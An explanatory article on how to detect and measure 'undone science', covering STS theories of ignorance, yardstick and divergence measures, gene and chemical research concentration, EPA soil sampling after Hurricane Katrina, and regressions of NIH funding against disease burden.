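# Detecting Undone Science by Measuring Absences in Research Portfolios

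## What undone science is and what measuring it requires

Undone science is research that scientists and funders leave unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though some group outside the research agenda thinks it worth doing. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), a field of social science that studies how people produce knowledge and technology. For example, people who live beside a refinery might suspect that its fumes make them ill and find that hardly anyone has investigated. Most early writing on the subject describes such cases one at a time. To measure undone science, researchers have to state how much research is missing and what they are comparing it with.

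*Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) provides the usual definition. It applies the term to areas of research that social movements and other civil society organisations identify as having potentially broad social benefit, but that remain "unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored". Anyone with the right records can check whether an area lacks money or papers. Most of the difficulty in measuring undone science comes from judging an area's social value, which under this definition is done by people outside the laboratory.

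### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "undone science" goes back at least to *Science Studies and Activism* (Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2002), a discussion paper about what STS scholars should study. The field had become good at explaining how scientists settle controversies and establish facts, but it offered much less on projects that nobody began and methods that everybody dismissed without consideration. The paper used "the problem of undone science" to describe a possible systematic distortion in the total research portfolio of a field, or even a society. This portfolio is all the projects the field or society supports, seen as one distribution over topics. The paper suggested cultural blinders, science policy that shuts out the people affected, and the momentum of existing work as causes. It added that often no group has both the money and the interest to get a topic studied.

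David Hess, a co-author of that paper, then built the idea into a theory of social movements. As Frickel and colleagues summarise it, elites set the agenda for public and private funding, and research keeps getting more expensive, so existing knowledge tends to suit the interests of privileged groups. A movement that challenges an industry then finds that the studies it needs do not exist. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree with one another, and some projects need no grant. Hess's later book, in a passage quoted in Science for the People's *Science as Social Struggle*, calls undone science a "structured absence" that grows out of inequality and shows in what funders treat as important. If the absence is structured, it should leave a pattern across topics that can be tested against data.

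The 2010 article did not try to do that. It rests on four case studies, three of them about health and the environment, and draws mostly on interviews and fieldwork. The article states that it cannot settle how far its findings generalise. One of the studies, Joanna Kempner's interviews with researchers, found scientists avoiding certain work for fear of activists, which complicates the picture of movements as the victims of undone science.

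### Unanswered questions and unstudied ones

Most open questions in science are not undone science. A question is unanswered if people have worked on it without success, and unstudied if hardly anyone has worked on it. Sahra Gibbon, whose fieldwork in a prominent British breast cancer charity is another of the four studies, describes a research culture focused above all on finding a cure and sustained by a century of philanthropy and public donations. Many people were looking for a cure, so that question was unanswered. Whether pollutants and other environmental exposures cause breast cancer was closer to an unstudied question, because mainstream research concentrated on the genes and lifestyles of individual women and gave environmental causes little attention.

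A question that researchers have tried and failed to answer and one that nobody has studied look the same to someone who wants the answer, since in both cases it is unknown. But years of unsuccessful work produce failed trials, inconclusive papers and rival theories that make the open question visible in the literature, while an unstudied question leaves almost nothing there. Telling the two apart therefore requires looking at effort (who is working on the question, and with how much money) rather than at the state of knowledge.

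People outside science are often the first to notice an unstudied question. For *Using Institutional Ethnography to Examine the Social Organization of Absence*, McCauley (2014) interviewed 19 people in volunteer groups that monitor water quality around Cincinnati. Each had an unanswered question about a local waterway. A kayaker wanted to know whether the water was safe for recreation, an angler whether the fish were safe to eat, and a farmer whether fertiliser from the farm was reaching the stream. These questions were fairly simple, and the volunteers set about answering them with samples, a laboratory and some expert supervision.

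Undone science is research that nobody has done, so it also differs from manufactured doubt, which obscures research that exists. The same literature covers both. In *Why Science Does Not Know*, a history of the idea of scientific ignorance, Wehling observes that agnotology, the study of how people produce ignorance, has concentrated on companies that cast doubt on findings they dislike. The standard case is the tobacco industry's long campaign to obscure the link between smoking and lung cancer.

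### Kinds of ignorance

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "specified ignorance". His 1987 definition, quoted by Wehling, is "the express recognition of what is not yet known" but has to become known before knowledge can grow further. The open problems listed at the end of a good paper are an example. Merton saw that specifying ignorance well takes theory and skill, and that scientists of different schools specify different problems. Wehling points out that this implies there is also ignorance that nobody specifies, which Merton never examined. It may go unspecified because it seems unimportant, is hard to study with existing methods, or promises little funding or prestige. The sociologist of science Harriet Zuckerman had already noted in 1978 that scientists can also specify a gap and then, because of their theoretical commitments, decide that it does not merit study.

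Matthias Gross's later classification, which Frickel and colleagues adopt, makes that decision explicit. Nonknowledge is a known unknown that people consider worth pursuing. Negative knowledge is knowledge that people judge not worth having or too dangerous to produce. Nescience is an unknown unknown, a gap that nobody is aware of, and it makes surprises possible.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer, fit the last category. Chemists first made them at the end of the 1920s, and according to Wehling, some risk assessment preceded mass production in the 1930s. Nobody considered that the gases might rise to the stratosphere and break up there. No audit of research in 1930 would have flagged "effects of CFCs on ozone" as a neglected topic, because no one had thought of it. Undone science is in most cases a known unknown. Someone must have thought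 of a question before anyone can show that it goes unstudied, and this is a hard limit on everything that follows.

The distinction between nonknowledge and negative knowledge, by contrast, depends on whether people think a gap is worth filling. Two parties can agree about what nobody knows and still disagree about whether to find out. Jeff Howard's contribution to the 2010 article gives an example from the controversy over chlorine chemistry around the Great Lakes. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, argued that industry should phase out most uses of chlorine. They saw the lack of systematic research into chlorine-free substitutes as an obvious gap, and considered the research feasible and overdue. The chemical industry, which had the money for such research, regarded chlorine as technically and economically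 inevitable and saw the research as ideological. One supporter of the industry called the programme "a veiled attempt to return to a pre-industrial Eden".

So one gap was nonknowledge to the campaign group and negative knowledge to the potential funder. The campaigners weighed the research against the harm they expected from thousands of poorly understood chemicals, while the industry weighed it against other uses of its laboratories and against products it already sold. The disagreement also ran the other way, since Greenpeace thought further research on chlorinated chemicals deserved less attention. The classification does not establish who is right. A funder who declines a topic may be protecting an interest or may have noticed that the topic is a poor use of money, and the gap is the same size in either case.

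### What a measurement has to contain

The methods for detecting undone science use quite different data but have the same four parts. A supply measure records how much research each topic gets, in money, grants, papers, trials or working time. A yardstick is an independent standard for how much research each topic should get. A gap measure shows how far the supply departs from the yardstick. The fourth part is evidence that the gap is systematic, meaning that it persists and is explained by how institutions fund, reward or punish research.

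When people measure absences in research, they most often leave out the standard of comparison. Woodhouse and colleagues cite a calculation by the sociologist Wesley Shrum that, of the 366 articles two leading STS journals published in ten years, three dealt with agriculture in less-developed countries. That 0.8 percent is very low compared with the share of humanity that farms in poor countries. It is hard to say whether it is low compared with the share of all technologies that an STS scholar might reasonably study. The figure seems damning only because readers supply an unstated standard. Rappert (2015), in *Sensing Absence*, makes the same point about the evening news. To say that a topic is missing from the bulletin, one must already have judged how much coverage it should get.

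An invented example shows how much the choice of yardstick matters. Suppose a field covers three diseases and published 100 papers last year, 70 on disease A, 25 on B and 5 on C. The table compares these counts with three possible yardsticks, each scaled to total 100 so that its entries are the number of papers each disease "should" have.

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C | Papers in the wrong place |
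|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 70 | 25 | 5 | – |
| Yardstick: share of deaths | 70 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Yardstick: share of disability | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Yardstick: patients' priorities | 49 | 50 | 1 | 25 |

If deaths are the standard, there is no gap, and C gets few papers because it kills few people. If disability is the standard, C gets an eighth of the papers it should. If patients' priorities are the standard, C gets five times its share, and B is the neglected disease, even though it has five times as many papers as C. The publication counts are the same in every row. Someone who sees only C's 5 papers and thinks it is neglected is probably comparing them with an equal split of 33 papers per disease, which is itself a strange standard.

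Two simple gap measures are at work here. Write $s_i$ for topic $i$'s share of the supply and $y_i$ for its share under the yardstick. The ratio $s_i / y_i$ picks out individual topics: 1 means a match, and anything well below 1 suggests a shortfall. For the whole portfolio one can use

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i - y_i|,$$

which is the fraction of the research that would have to move to another topic for supply to match the yardstick. (The half is there because every misplaced paper counts twice, as a surplus in one topic and a shortfall in another.) $D$ is a simple case of a divergence, a measure of how much one distribution over topics differs from another. The ratio and $D$ can give quite different impressions. A topic that deserves 1 percent of the research and gets none has a ratio of zero, the worst possible, and yet if everything else is about right $D$ is only 0.01. For undone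 science, where the neglected topic may be small, an overall figure can hide exactly the thing one is looking for.

Counting papers alone has a worse problem. If the list of topics comes from the papers, a disease that nobody has published on has no column in the table, so its zero never appears. The yardstick therefore sets how large each topic should be and also supplies topics that the literature lacks.

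Woodhouse and colleagues conceded that nobody can calculate the correct balance of research goals, so a charge of imbalance can never be conclusive. They are right, but a yardstick can still support a conditional claim, for example that if research should follow disability, then disease C gets an eighth of its share. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say what is wrong with the yardstick, and that argument is more useful than an exchange of impressions. Rappert similarly recommends identifying absences for a stated purpose rather than for all purposes at once.

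The choice of whom to ask can still determine the result. Few of the women Gibbon interviewed at the breast cancer charity thought they influenced its research agenda, and some felt that laypeople should not. A measure based on their views would probably have reproduced the charity's existing priorities. Activists who worry about pollution could also fairly claim to speak for patients, but a measure based on their views would have put environmental causes near the top.

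Supply is mostly easier to measure, but measuring it also requires deciding what counts. Ohio's environmental agency uses only water data that meet the standards of its Credible Data Program, and only level-three data can serve regulatory purposes. McCauley found that only the two wealthiest volunteer groups in the study held level-two certification, which took each about eighty staff hours a year to renew, and that both had decided against level three. The uncertified groups followed the state's procedures anyway. A tally of regulatory-grade data would miss everything these volunteers had measured and would count streams with only uncertified samples as unstudied.

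The remaining question is whether a gap is systematic. Disease C might have had one bad year, it might be unusually hard to investigate (some undone science may be undoable), or the proposals may have been weak. $D$ does not show whether any of these explains the gap. An observed mechanism would help, and Wehling describes one from June Jeon's ethnography of scientists who abandon a topic when its funding runs out. These scientists came to see moving on as a sign of maturity and openness to new challenges, and no longer saw the financial pressure behind it.

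### Studying what is not there

STS scholars addressed the problem of method in a 2014 special issue of *Social Epistemology*. In *Absences*, Frickel (2014) argues that theories of absence had developed faster than ways to investigate absences, and offers ten methodological considerations as a provisional foundation for empirical work. In a passage that Rappert quotes, Frickel also criticizes STS for studying the production of knowledge far more than its non-production, and beginnings and successes more than endings and failures.

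The note's illustration comes from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Frickel's *On missing New Orleans* had already examined soil contamination in the city, including how knowledge about old industrial contaminants became hidden and, in effect, lost. Such cases are hard to detect by counting publications, because an archive might contain research on the topic even though the people living on the soil don't have that knowledge.

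*Agnotology* (Croissant, 2014), in the same issue, proposes properties for comparing cases of ignorance: chronicity, granularity, scale, intentionality, and ontology in relation to epistemology. The last is hard to record as a variable. The others, taken in their ordinary senses, correspond to choices that anyone measuring a gap has to make. Chronicity (how long an absence has lasted) and intentionality (whether anyone intended it) both bear on whether the absence is systematic. Scale is the choice between auditing a laboratory, a funder or a whole discipline.

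Granularity is perhaps the easiest to get wrong. Gwen Ottinger's study of air pollution, the remaining case in the 2010 article, concerns communities next to refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana and California. For a broad picture of air quality, regulators there sample for twenty-four hours every sixth day and compare averages with a legal standard. Residents cared about the peaks that occur when a plant flares or has an accident, and used cheap "bucket" samplers to collect a few minutes of air at the worst moments. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, documented high concentrations of toxic compounds, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme in 2002, but it too was designed around long-term averages. Defining the topic as "air monitoring" would therefore show a sharp rise in supply in Norco and miss the gap in research on the health effects of short peaks, which was about as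 wide as before.

Croissant also names a lack of symmetry in explanation and representation as a difficulty for the whole enterprise. In practice, a study that does not exist lacks the date, the authors who can be asked why they did it, and the grant number that an existing study usually has.

Gaudet (2014), in *Absence and Presence in Science*, a reply to both articles, takes up several of Frickel's recommendations: measuring the relations in which absences occur, looking for causes, comparing multiple cases, and staying alert to the absences that one's own research creates. To measure relations, Gaudet proposes social network analysis, which maps who is connected to whom. In one basic research laboratory, the map of the principal investigator's contacts contained no commercial or economic actors, and interviews with people in the laboratory confirmed this. This shows that a researcher can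 document an absence and check it against a second source, though the example covers only a single laboratory. The method also needs a standard of comparison, because many other kinds of people were missing from the map too, and only a theory of how science connects to industry makes the missing companies worth reporting.

Gaudet also distinguishes active non-knowledge, which is ignorance that scientists take into account when they plan and theorise, from latent non-knowledge, which they do not take into account, although people outside science may be well aware of it. The Cincinnati kayaker's question was presumably latent before the volunteers got to work. Gaudet also borrows a warning from Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, that identifying a thing's function does not explain how it came about. In the case of undone science, an industry may benefit from the absence of research on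 its products without having helped cause it. Showing that the industry did help cause it takes evidence about grants, rules and decisions.

Rappert doubts that any single technique can detect undone science, because every method of looking also determines what goes unseen. He warns in particular against treating absences as whatever remains after listing what a field studies. This objection is strong against an audit that relies on one list of topics and one standard, but weaker against several audits that use different lists and standards. If a topic looks understudied when judged by disease burden, by patients' priorities and by researchers' own accounts of what they dropped, one method's blind spot is unlikely to explain the result.

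## Checking research against a complete list of what could be studied

A count of papers leaves out topics that have none, but an analyst can find them by looking for entries with no research in a complete list of possible objects of study, if someone has already made one for another purpose. For example, geneticists have catalogued the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, governments keep inventories of industrial chemicals, and the United States census divides cities into numbered blocks.

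An analyst first obtains a list of what could be studied that does not depend on the research literature, then matches papers or samples to each entry, plots how attention is distributed across the entries, and tests which properties of an entry predict how much attention it gets.

Matching papers to a list of genes takes care, because a paper that mentions forty genes should not count as forty papers. Analysts often divide its credit among the genes instead. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, divided each paper's credit among proteins according to how often it mentioned them. They also removed 111 proteins that mostly serve as clinical markers, because medical reports routinely mention these without investigating what they do.

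To express the unevenness as one number, Phan and colleagues borrowed the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality. If entry $i$ receives $x_i$ papers, there are $n$ entries and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

$G$ is 0 when every entry gets the same amount and approaches 1 when a single entry out of many gets everything. In the invented field of three diseases with 70, 25 and 5 papers, $G$ is 0.43. For human proteins, Phan and colleagues found 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022, far above the coefficient for incomes in any country. But the Gini coefficient measures distance from an equal split, so it would also be high if researchers had correctly picked out the important proteins and left the rest alone. Most of the argument therefore depends on the fourth step.

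### Why a few genes get most of the papers

*Functionally Enigmatic Genes* (2014) calls the genes with almost no literature the "ignorome". These then made up more than a third of protein-coding genes, and the paper asks whether social habit or unusual biology explains why they are so little studied. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues investigated this question in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018). By their count, 5 percent of human protein-coding genes accounted for half of the publications, and 27 percent had never been the subject of a full publication.

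Researchers collected 430 features of each gene and its products, such as the gene's length, the protein's electric charge and the amount of RNA in various tissues, but none that recorded the history of research on the gene. They trained a machine-learning model on 90 percent of the genes, used it to predict the number of papers on the other 10 percent, and repeated this at least 400 times with different random splits. The predicted and actual rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Using only fifteen of the features worked almost as well (0.61). Biologists had already suspected that all fifteen affected how easily traditional methods could handle a gene. For example, a protein that cells make in bulk is easier to find.

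Convenience may not explain everything, because some of the fifteen features record how badly people or cells tolerate mutations in a gene, which is a reasonable sign that the gene matters. Stoeger and colleagues also found that the most-studied genes are three to five times more likely to show such intolerance or to have links to human traits, which they contrast with a 13-fold difference in attention between the most- and least-studied genes. But the two multiples measure different things, and nobody has shown that the number of papers on a gene should be proportional to how likely the gene is to matter.

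The funding data are more persuasive. The model's features, together with the dates when scientists first described related genes in other organisms, predicted spending per gene by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features about known links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* that databases of disease links favour genes with a long research history. If anything, this bias should have helped the disease links predict funding.

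It is less clear whether the neglected genes are still hard to study. Stoeger and colleagues found that 83 percent of the genes without a full publication had existing data that could guide experiments, and concluded that the old obstacles no longer apply. Eswaran and colleagues found that little-studied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, active in fewer tissues and less active overall, with a median expression about a quarter of that of the 500 most-studied genes. A young gene may have no counterpart in a mouse or a fly, in which case the standard laboratory animals are of little use. Having some data does not make these genes as easy to study as the famous ones.

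Both analyses also underrepresent the most obscure genes, which are the ones we would most like to know about. A complete list is attractive partly because it includes genes with no papers, but Stoeger and colleagues included only genes with at least one research paper, and their main model needed a full set of features, which a third of the named genes lacked. Eswaran and colleagues drew their little-studied group from genes with at least ten papers.

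### The pull of earlier research

Genes described by 1991 make up 16 percent of all genes, but Stoeger and colleagues found that they accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. Phan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the attention human proteins had accumulated by 2013 and the attention they gained over the following decade. Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" to describe how famous scientists attract more credit because they are famous, and researchers now apply it to famous topics as well.

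A correlation over time may reflect a Matthew effect, in which old papers cause new ones by supplying reagents, data and reviewers who know the subject. It may also arise because some lasting property of the gene, such as its importance, attracts papers in every decade. Gene families help to separate these explanations because their members are chemically similar. Stoeger and colleagues found that the first-numbered member of a family, such as AKT1, generally has more papers than the second, AKT2. Early discovery therefore seems to lead to more papers, unless the member found first was also easier to work with.

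COVID-19 was another test because it was a new disease with no literature of its own. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, compared the early papers with genome-wide datasets that pointed to human genes likely to matter in the disease. Researchers had ignored those genes unless they were well studied before the pandemic. The comparison could not establish how important each gene was to COVID-19, and it came too early to include many follow-up studies.

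Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the stage of research at which understudied genes drop out. They used experiments that examine most of the genome at once, so nobody has to choose a gene beforehand. For each experiment, they compared the genes with a statistically significant result (the "hits") with the genes mentioned in the published title or abstract.

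| Type of experiment | Studies | Hit genes | Hits named in a title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity (transcriptomics) | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Switching genes off (CRISPR screens) | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Proteins that bind together (affinity purification) | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Gene variants linked to traits (genome-wide association) | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

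The small percentages prove little by themselves, because 148 abstracts could not name 18,295 genes. But in the transcriptomics studies, the hits overall had received about as much earlier attention as protein-coding genes in general, while the 161 genes named in abstracts had received far more. The experiments were finding little-studied genes, and the scientists left them out at some point between getting the results and writing the abstract. Genome-wide association studies are a partial exception, since their typical hit was already better studied than 75 percent of genes. Later papers that cited these studies also focused mostly on well-studied genes.

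Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that writing about less-studied genes lowers a paper's citations, which might have explained why scientists leave these genes out. In the general literature, papers on less-studied genes have typically collected more citations since 2001, and for high-throughput methods like those in the table there was no significant relationship. These results cover only published papers, and a paper on an unknown gene may have had to be unusually good to be published. Of 45 factors previously proposed as influences on the choice of genes, 33 were significantly associated with it in at least one type of experiment. The most informative numerical factor was the number of existing papers on a gene. The data cannot show whether scientists drop the genes when choosing follow-up experiments, drafting the text or cutting it to length.

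### Chemicals in commerce

Research on pollution is similarly concentrated. In *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011) used the registry numbers that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to individual substances. They extracted 760,056 links between an article and a substance from 119,636 articles published in 78 environmental journals between 2000 and 2009. Twenty environmental chemicals accounted for 12 percent of the links, and the top ten were all metals or metalloids. Part of the reason may be that a laboratory can produce hundreds of results a week for metals with a common, inexpensive instrument.

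Grandjean and colleagues also had a list of chemicals known to need research, a standard for comparison that the gene studies mostly lack. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had named thirteen widely produced chemicals as high priorities because so little was known about their hazards and people's exposure to them. These thirteen received 352 links in the decade, 242 of which went to a single substance, and the paper's table shows four with none. Six well-known pollutants, including benzene and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), received 8,267. That is about 1,400 links each, compared with 27 for the thirteen, although the gap is this large partly because Grandjean and colleagues chose the six as examples of well-studied substances. It is more telling that the EPA's call for research got almost no response, at least in the first three years. The thirteen attracted about 36 links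 a year before the EPA named them and 39 afterwards.

The journals alone still cannot show which chemicals have no articles. Muir, Getzinger and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Chemicals in Commerce Have Been Analyzed in Environmental Media?*, searched four decades of literature for substances that indexers had filed under "analytical study" and "pollutant", and found 19,776. They set aside pesticides and medicines, which have separate registers, and compared the rest with the industrial chemical inventories of the United States, the European Union and China. Only 4,253 substances appeared in both, or 4.8 percent of the combined inventories. (The abstract describes this the wrong way round, as about 5 percent of the measured substances. The actual share of measured substances on the inventories is about a quarter.)

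More than 95 percent of the listed industrial chemicals had no match in the measurement literature. This is partly because about 30 percent of inventory entries are mixtures or materials of variable composition, which are hard to match to a single compound. But removing all of them would raise the share with a match only to about 7 percent. Searches can also count irrelevant studies. When Muir and colleagues counted citations with a broader search for biological studies, the leading medicines included the cancer drug cisplatin, whereas ibuprofen and diclofenac lead in a German database of medicines found in the environment. The broader search had evidently picked up a great deal of hospital research.

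The pattern can change. Scientists first reported the fluorinated compound PFOS in the environment in 2001, and over the next twenty years its chemical family's share of all citations in that search grew from 0.05 to 1.2 percent. Muir and colleagues attribute such increases to new instruments, reference samples and information about toxicity. They suggest that regulators require manufacturers to supply a reference sample of each chemical they sell, which would make many unmeasured substances much easier to measure.

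### Soil samples after Hurricane Katrina

When the subject of research is a set of places, a map can serve as the complete list. Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans in 2005, and returning residents wanted to know whether the soil around their homes was safe. The EPA led a year of testing. In *Mapping knowledge investments in the aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Frickel, Campanella and Vincent (2009) plotted the EPA's 952 sampling points in Orleans Parish, which covers the city, and matched them to 7,231 flooded census blocks. Earlier research on environmental inequality had found, for instance, that hazardous waste sites in poor and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to be placed on the national clean-up list. This would suggest that the EPA tested those neighbourhoods less.

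Sampling points were denser in mostly Black and poorer areas. There was one point for every 4.7 blocks where at least 80 percent of residents were Black, compared with one for every 14 blocks where under 20 percent were Black. The poorest fifth of block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) had 45 percent of the points, and the richest fifth had 10 percent.

The size of the difference depends on the yardstick.

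| Flooded blocks | Share of blocks | Share of residents | Share of sampling points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% Black | 42% | 65% | 68% |
| Under 20% Black | 15% | 13% | 8% |
| No residents | 27% | 0% | 13% |

The mostly Black areas got 1.6 times their share of points relative to their number of blocks, but almost exactly their share relative to their population. Excluding points on uninhabited blocks, they got 77 percent of the remaining points with 65 percent of the residents, or 1.2 times their share, while the mostly white areas got about 0.7 times theirs. The points were still tilted toward mostly Black areas, but much less than the per-block comparison suggests.

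The samples were also tightly clustered. Frickel and colleagues found that much of the dense sampling was in a handful of neighbourhoods, often because the EPA or the public worried about hazards that predated the storm, such as a former landfill and an abandoned pesticide facility. The agency was adding to what it already knew about contaminated sites. Many residents of those neighbourhoods also knew about the contamination, while people in similar neighbourhoods without a known site gained little from the sampling. This looks like the pattern seen with genes and chemicals, though it is easier to defend here because a record of contamination is a sensible reason to look for more.

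Counting sampling points also doesn't show how many substances each sample was tested for. The agency tested each of the first citywide samples for about 195 substances. In February 2006 it returned to 32 "hot spots" and took 256 more samples, but tested each for only one or two of lead, arsenic and benzo(a)pyrene (a product of burning). Racially mixed blocks had relatively many samples but the fewest tests per sample.

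The EPA confined its assessment to flooded residential areas and largely ignored industrial and commercial land and the parts of the city that stayed dry. Frickel and colleagues also used flooded blocks as their list, so the shares above do not reflect these omissions, which a reader has to find in the agency's instructions.

Later studies of air-quality monitors have reached conflicting results, partly because they divide the map differently. *Making the Environmental Justice Grade* (Miranda and colleagues, 2011) compared whole counties and found that Black and Hispanic residents were more likely to have monitoring data, because monitors are mostly in cities. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Regulatory Air Quality Monitor Locations* (Kelly, Cova and colleagues, 2024) used much smaller areas and counted the monitors whose range covered each one. After allowing for population, it found slightly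 fewer particle monitors where minority groups made up more of the residents. *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors* (Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance to the nearest monitor. It found that poorer neighbourhoods were closer to a monitor in cities but farther from one in the countryside, and that most links with race were weak. The studies also differ in their dates and statistical controls, which may explain some of the disagreement.

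### What a list leaves out

A complete list shows which entries lack research, but not how much research each one deserves. Analysts even have to decide for themselves what counts as "unstudied". *Underexplored Molecular Mechanisms of Toxicity* (2024) sets the threshold at fewer than 200 papers per gene, though 200 papers would be a respectable literature in many fields. A chemical that never leaves a sealed reactor may not need any environmental measurements, and some genes probably matter less than others. Claiming that an entry deserves more work requires outside evidence, such as the EPA's list of priorities or, for diseases, the burden of illness they cause.

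The entries on a list are also objects, whereas undone science usually concerns questions about them. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44 percent of the genes an NIH programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on Alzheimer's. Some of those genes may have been studied extensively for other reasons, so counting papers per gene would miss the gap. Listing every pair of a gene and a disease instead would produce millions of entries, most of which would have no papers, for good reason.

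Many questions don't belong to any list. Nobody keeps an inventory of possible safety measures, social policies or ways to farm without a given pesticide. Even when an object is on a list, the important question about it may be missing, as the effect of CFCs on ozone was in the 1930s.

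## Comparing research with the burden of disease

Researchers can judge how much research a disease deserves by estimating the harm it does and comparing this with its share of research funding or papers. They usually measure the harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

A disease's burden in DALYs has two parts:

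$$\text{DALYs} = \text{years of life lost} + \text{years lived with disability}.$$

For each death, the years of life lost are the difference between the age at death and a reference life expectancy. Each year of illness is multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. For example, someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies thirty years early adds 10 × 0.2 + 30 = 32 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Most researchers take their figures from the Global Burden of Disease study, which publishes estimates by disease, country and year.

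The weights greatly affect how diseases rank. In the 2004 figures for North America, ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, killed 531,000 people, while depression killed about 1,000. Yet depression accounted for 4.6 million DALYs and heart disease for 3.0 million. Depression is therefore near the bottom of the list when diseases are ranked by deaths, but at the top when they are ranked by DALYs.

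### Reading a shortfall from a regression line

Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared NIH spending on 29 conditions with six measures of burden. DALYs predicted funding best, explaining 39 percent of its variation. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison with funding from 2006 and burden figures from 2004, the latest officials were likely to have had when deciding.

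The method is to fit a line through the data and see which diseases lie far from it. A few conditions get far more money than the rest (AIDS got $2.9 billion, and the median condition $335 million), so analysts take logarithms first. If $F_i$ is the funding for disease $i$ and $D_i$ its DALYs, the line is

$$\log F_i = a + b \log D_i + e_i.$$

The residual $e_i$ is the part of funding that burden does not predict. Analysts read a positive residual as overfunding and a negative one as underfunding, usually after converting it back to dollars. Because funding and DALYs are both in logarithms, doubling a disease's DALYs multiplies its predicted funding by $2^b$. Gillum and colleagues estimated this multiple at 1.37, which makes $b$ about 0.45. DALYs explained 33 percent of the variation in log funding.

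The table shows six of the 29 conditions, with amounts in millions of dollars. The last column shows what each condition would have received if the NIH had divided the $11.9 billion it spent on all 29 in proportion to DALYs. This calculation is not part of the study.

| Condition | DALYs (thousands) | Actual funding | Funding predicted by the regression | Difference | Strictly proportional funding |
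|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4,564 | 335 | 1,054 | −719 | 1,979 |
| Injuries | 4,484 | 355 | 1,046 | −691 | 1,945 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 1,647 | 67 | 680 | −613 | 714 |
| Perinatal conditions | 793 | 789 | 492 | +297 | 344 |
| AIDS | 583 | 2,902 | 428 | +2,474 | 253 |
| Tuberculosis | 10 | 150 | 61 | +89 | 4 |

Ranking diseases by their shortfall in dollars draws attention to big diseases, whereas ranking them by the ratio of actual to predicted funding draws attention to small ones. Depression has the largest shortfall in dollars but comes fifth by ratio, behind COPD (a lung disease common among smokers), peptic ulcers, ear infections and uterine cancer. Depression got about a third of its predicted funding, and COPD got a tenth.

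The regression is also a more lenient standard than it appears, because "predicted" funding is what the NIH typically gives a disease of that size, and larger diseases typically get less money per DALY. Measured against funding strictly proportional to DALYs, depression's shortfall would be $1.6 billion instead of $0.7 billion. A residual can show that the NIH underfunds a disease relative to others of similar size, but not that it gives too little to large diseases as a group, because the regression line already reflects that pattern.

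### How the model decides the verdict

Gillum and colleagues also fitted a model in which a disease with no burden must get no money. Under this model, perinatal conditions, which affect babies around the time of birth, went from $297 million overfunded to $194 million underfunded. The zero-funding requirement may not be the only reason, because the model also adjusts for hospital discharges and average hospital charges. Its predictions for the 29 conditions total about $16.1 billion, but the NIH spent only $11.9 billion on them. A condition can therefore get much less than predicted and still have a generous share of the actual budget. Perinatal conditions got $445 million more than they would if that budget were divided in proportion to DALYs.

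AIDS comes out far ahead in every version of the comparison, and depression and COPD are always far behind. Gross and colleagues found that AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were relatively well funded whichever of three burden measures they used to calculate expected funding, but whether some other diseases were well funded depended on the measure.

Adding variables to a model can hide the neglect it is meant to detect. When Gillum and colleagues added the revenue of charities devoted to each disease, the model explained 41 percent of the variation, and the shortfall for injuries shrank from $691 million to $123 million. Alcohol abuse went from $202 million underfunded to $152 million overfunded. The new model predicts less public money for conditions whose charities have little revenue, so these conditions seem to get roughly what they should. But if charities bring in public money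 by lobbying, a lack of charity revenue may be a cause of neglect, and adjusting for it removes the evidence of that neglect.

Perinatal conditions also show that a gap can close without a change in policy. They were underfunded by $124 million in 1996 but later had a surplus. Gillum and colleagues attribute the surplus mainly to a 55 percent fall in the conditions' DALYs, since their funding had only kept pace with the NIH budget.

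### Two answers for the same year

Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, applied a logged regression to 46 diseases and found that DALYs explained 29 percent of the variation in 2019 NIH funding. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, also studied 2019 NIH funding but found that five measures of burden explained between 0.8 and 5.1 percent of the variation. The NIH seems to take some account of burden if the first estimate is right, but almost none if the second is.

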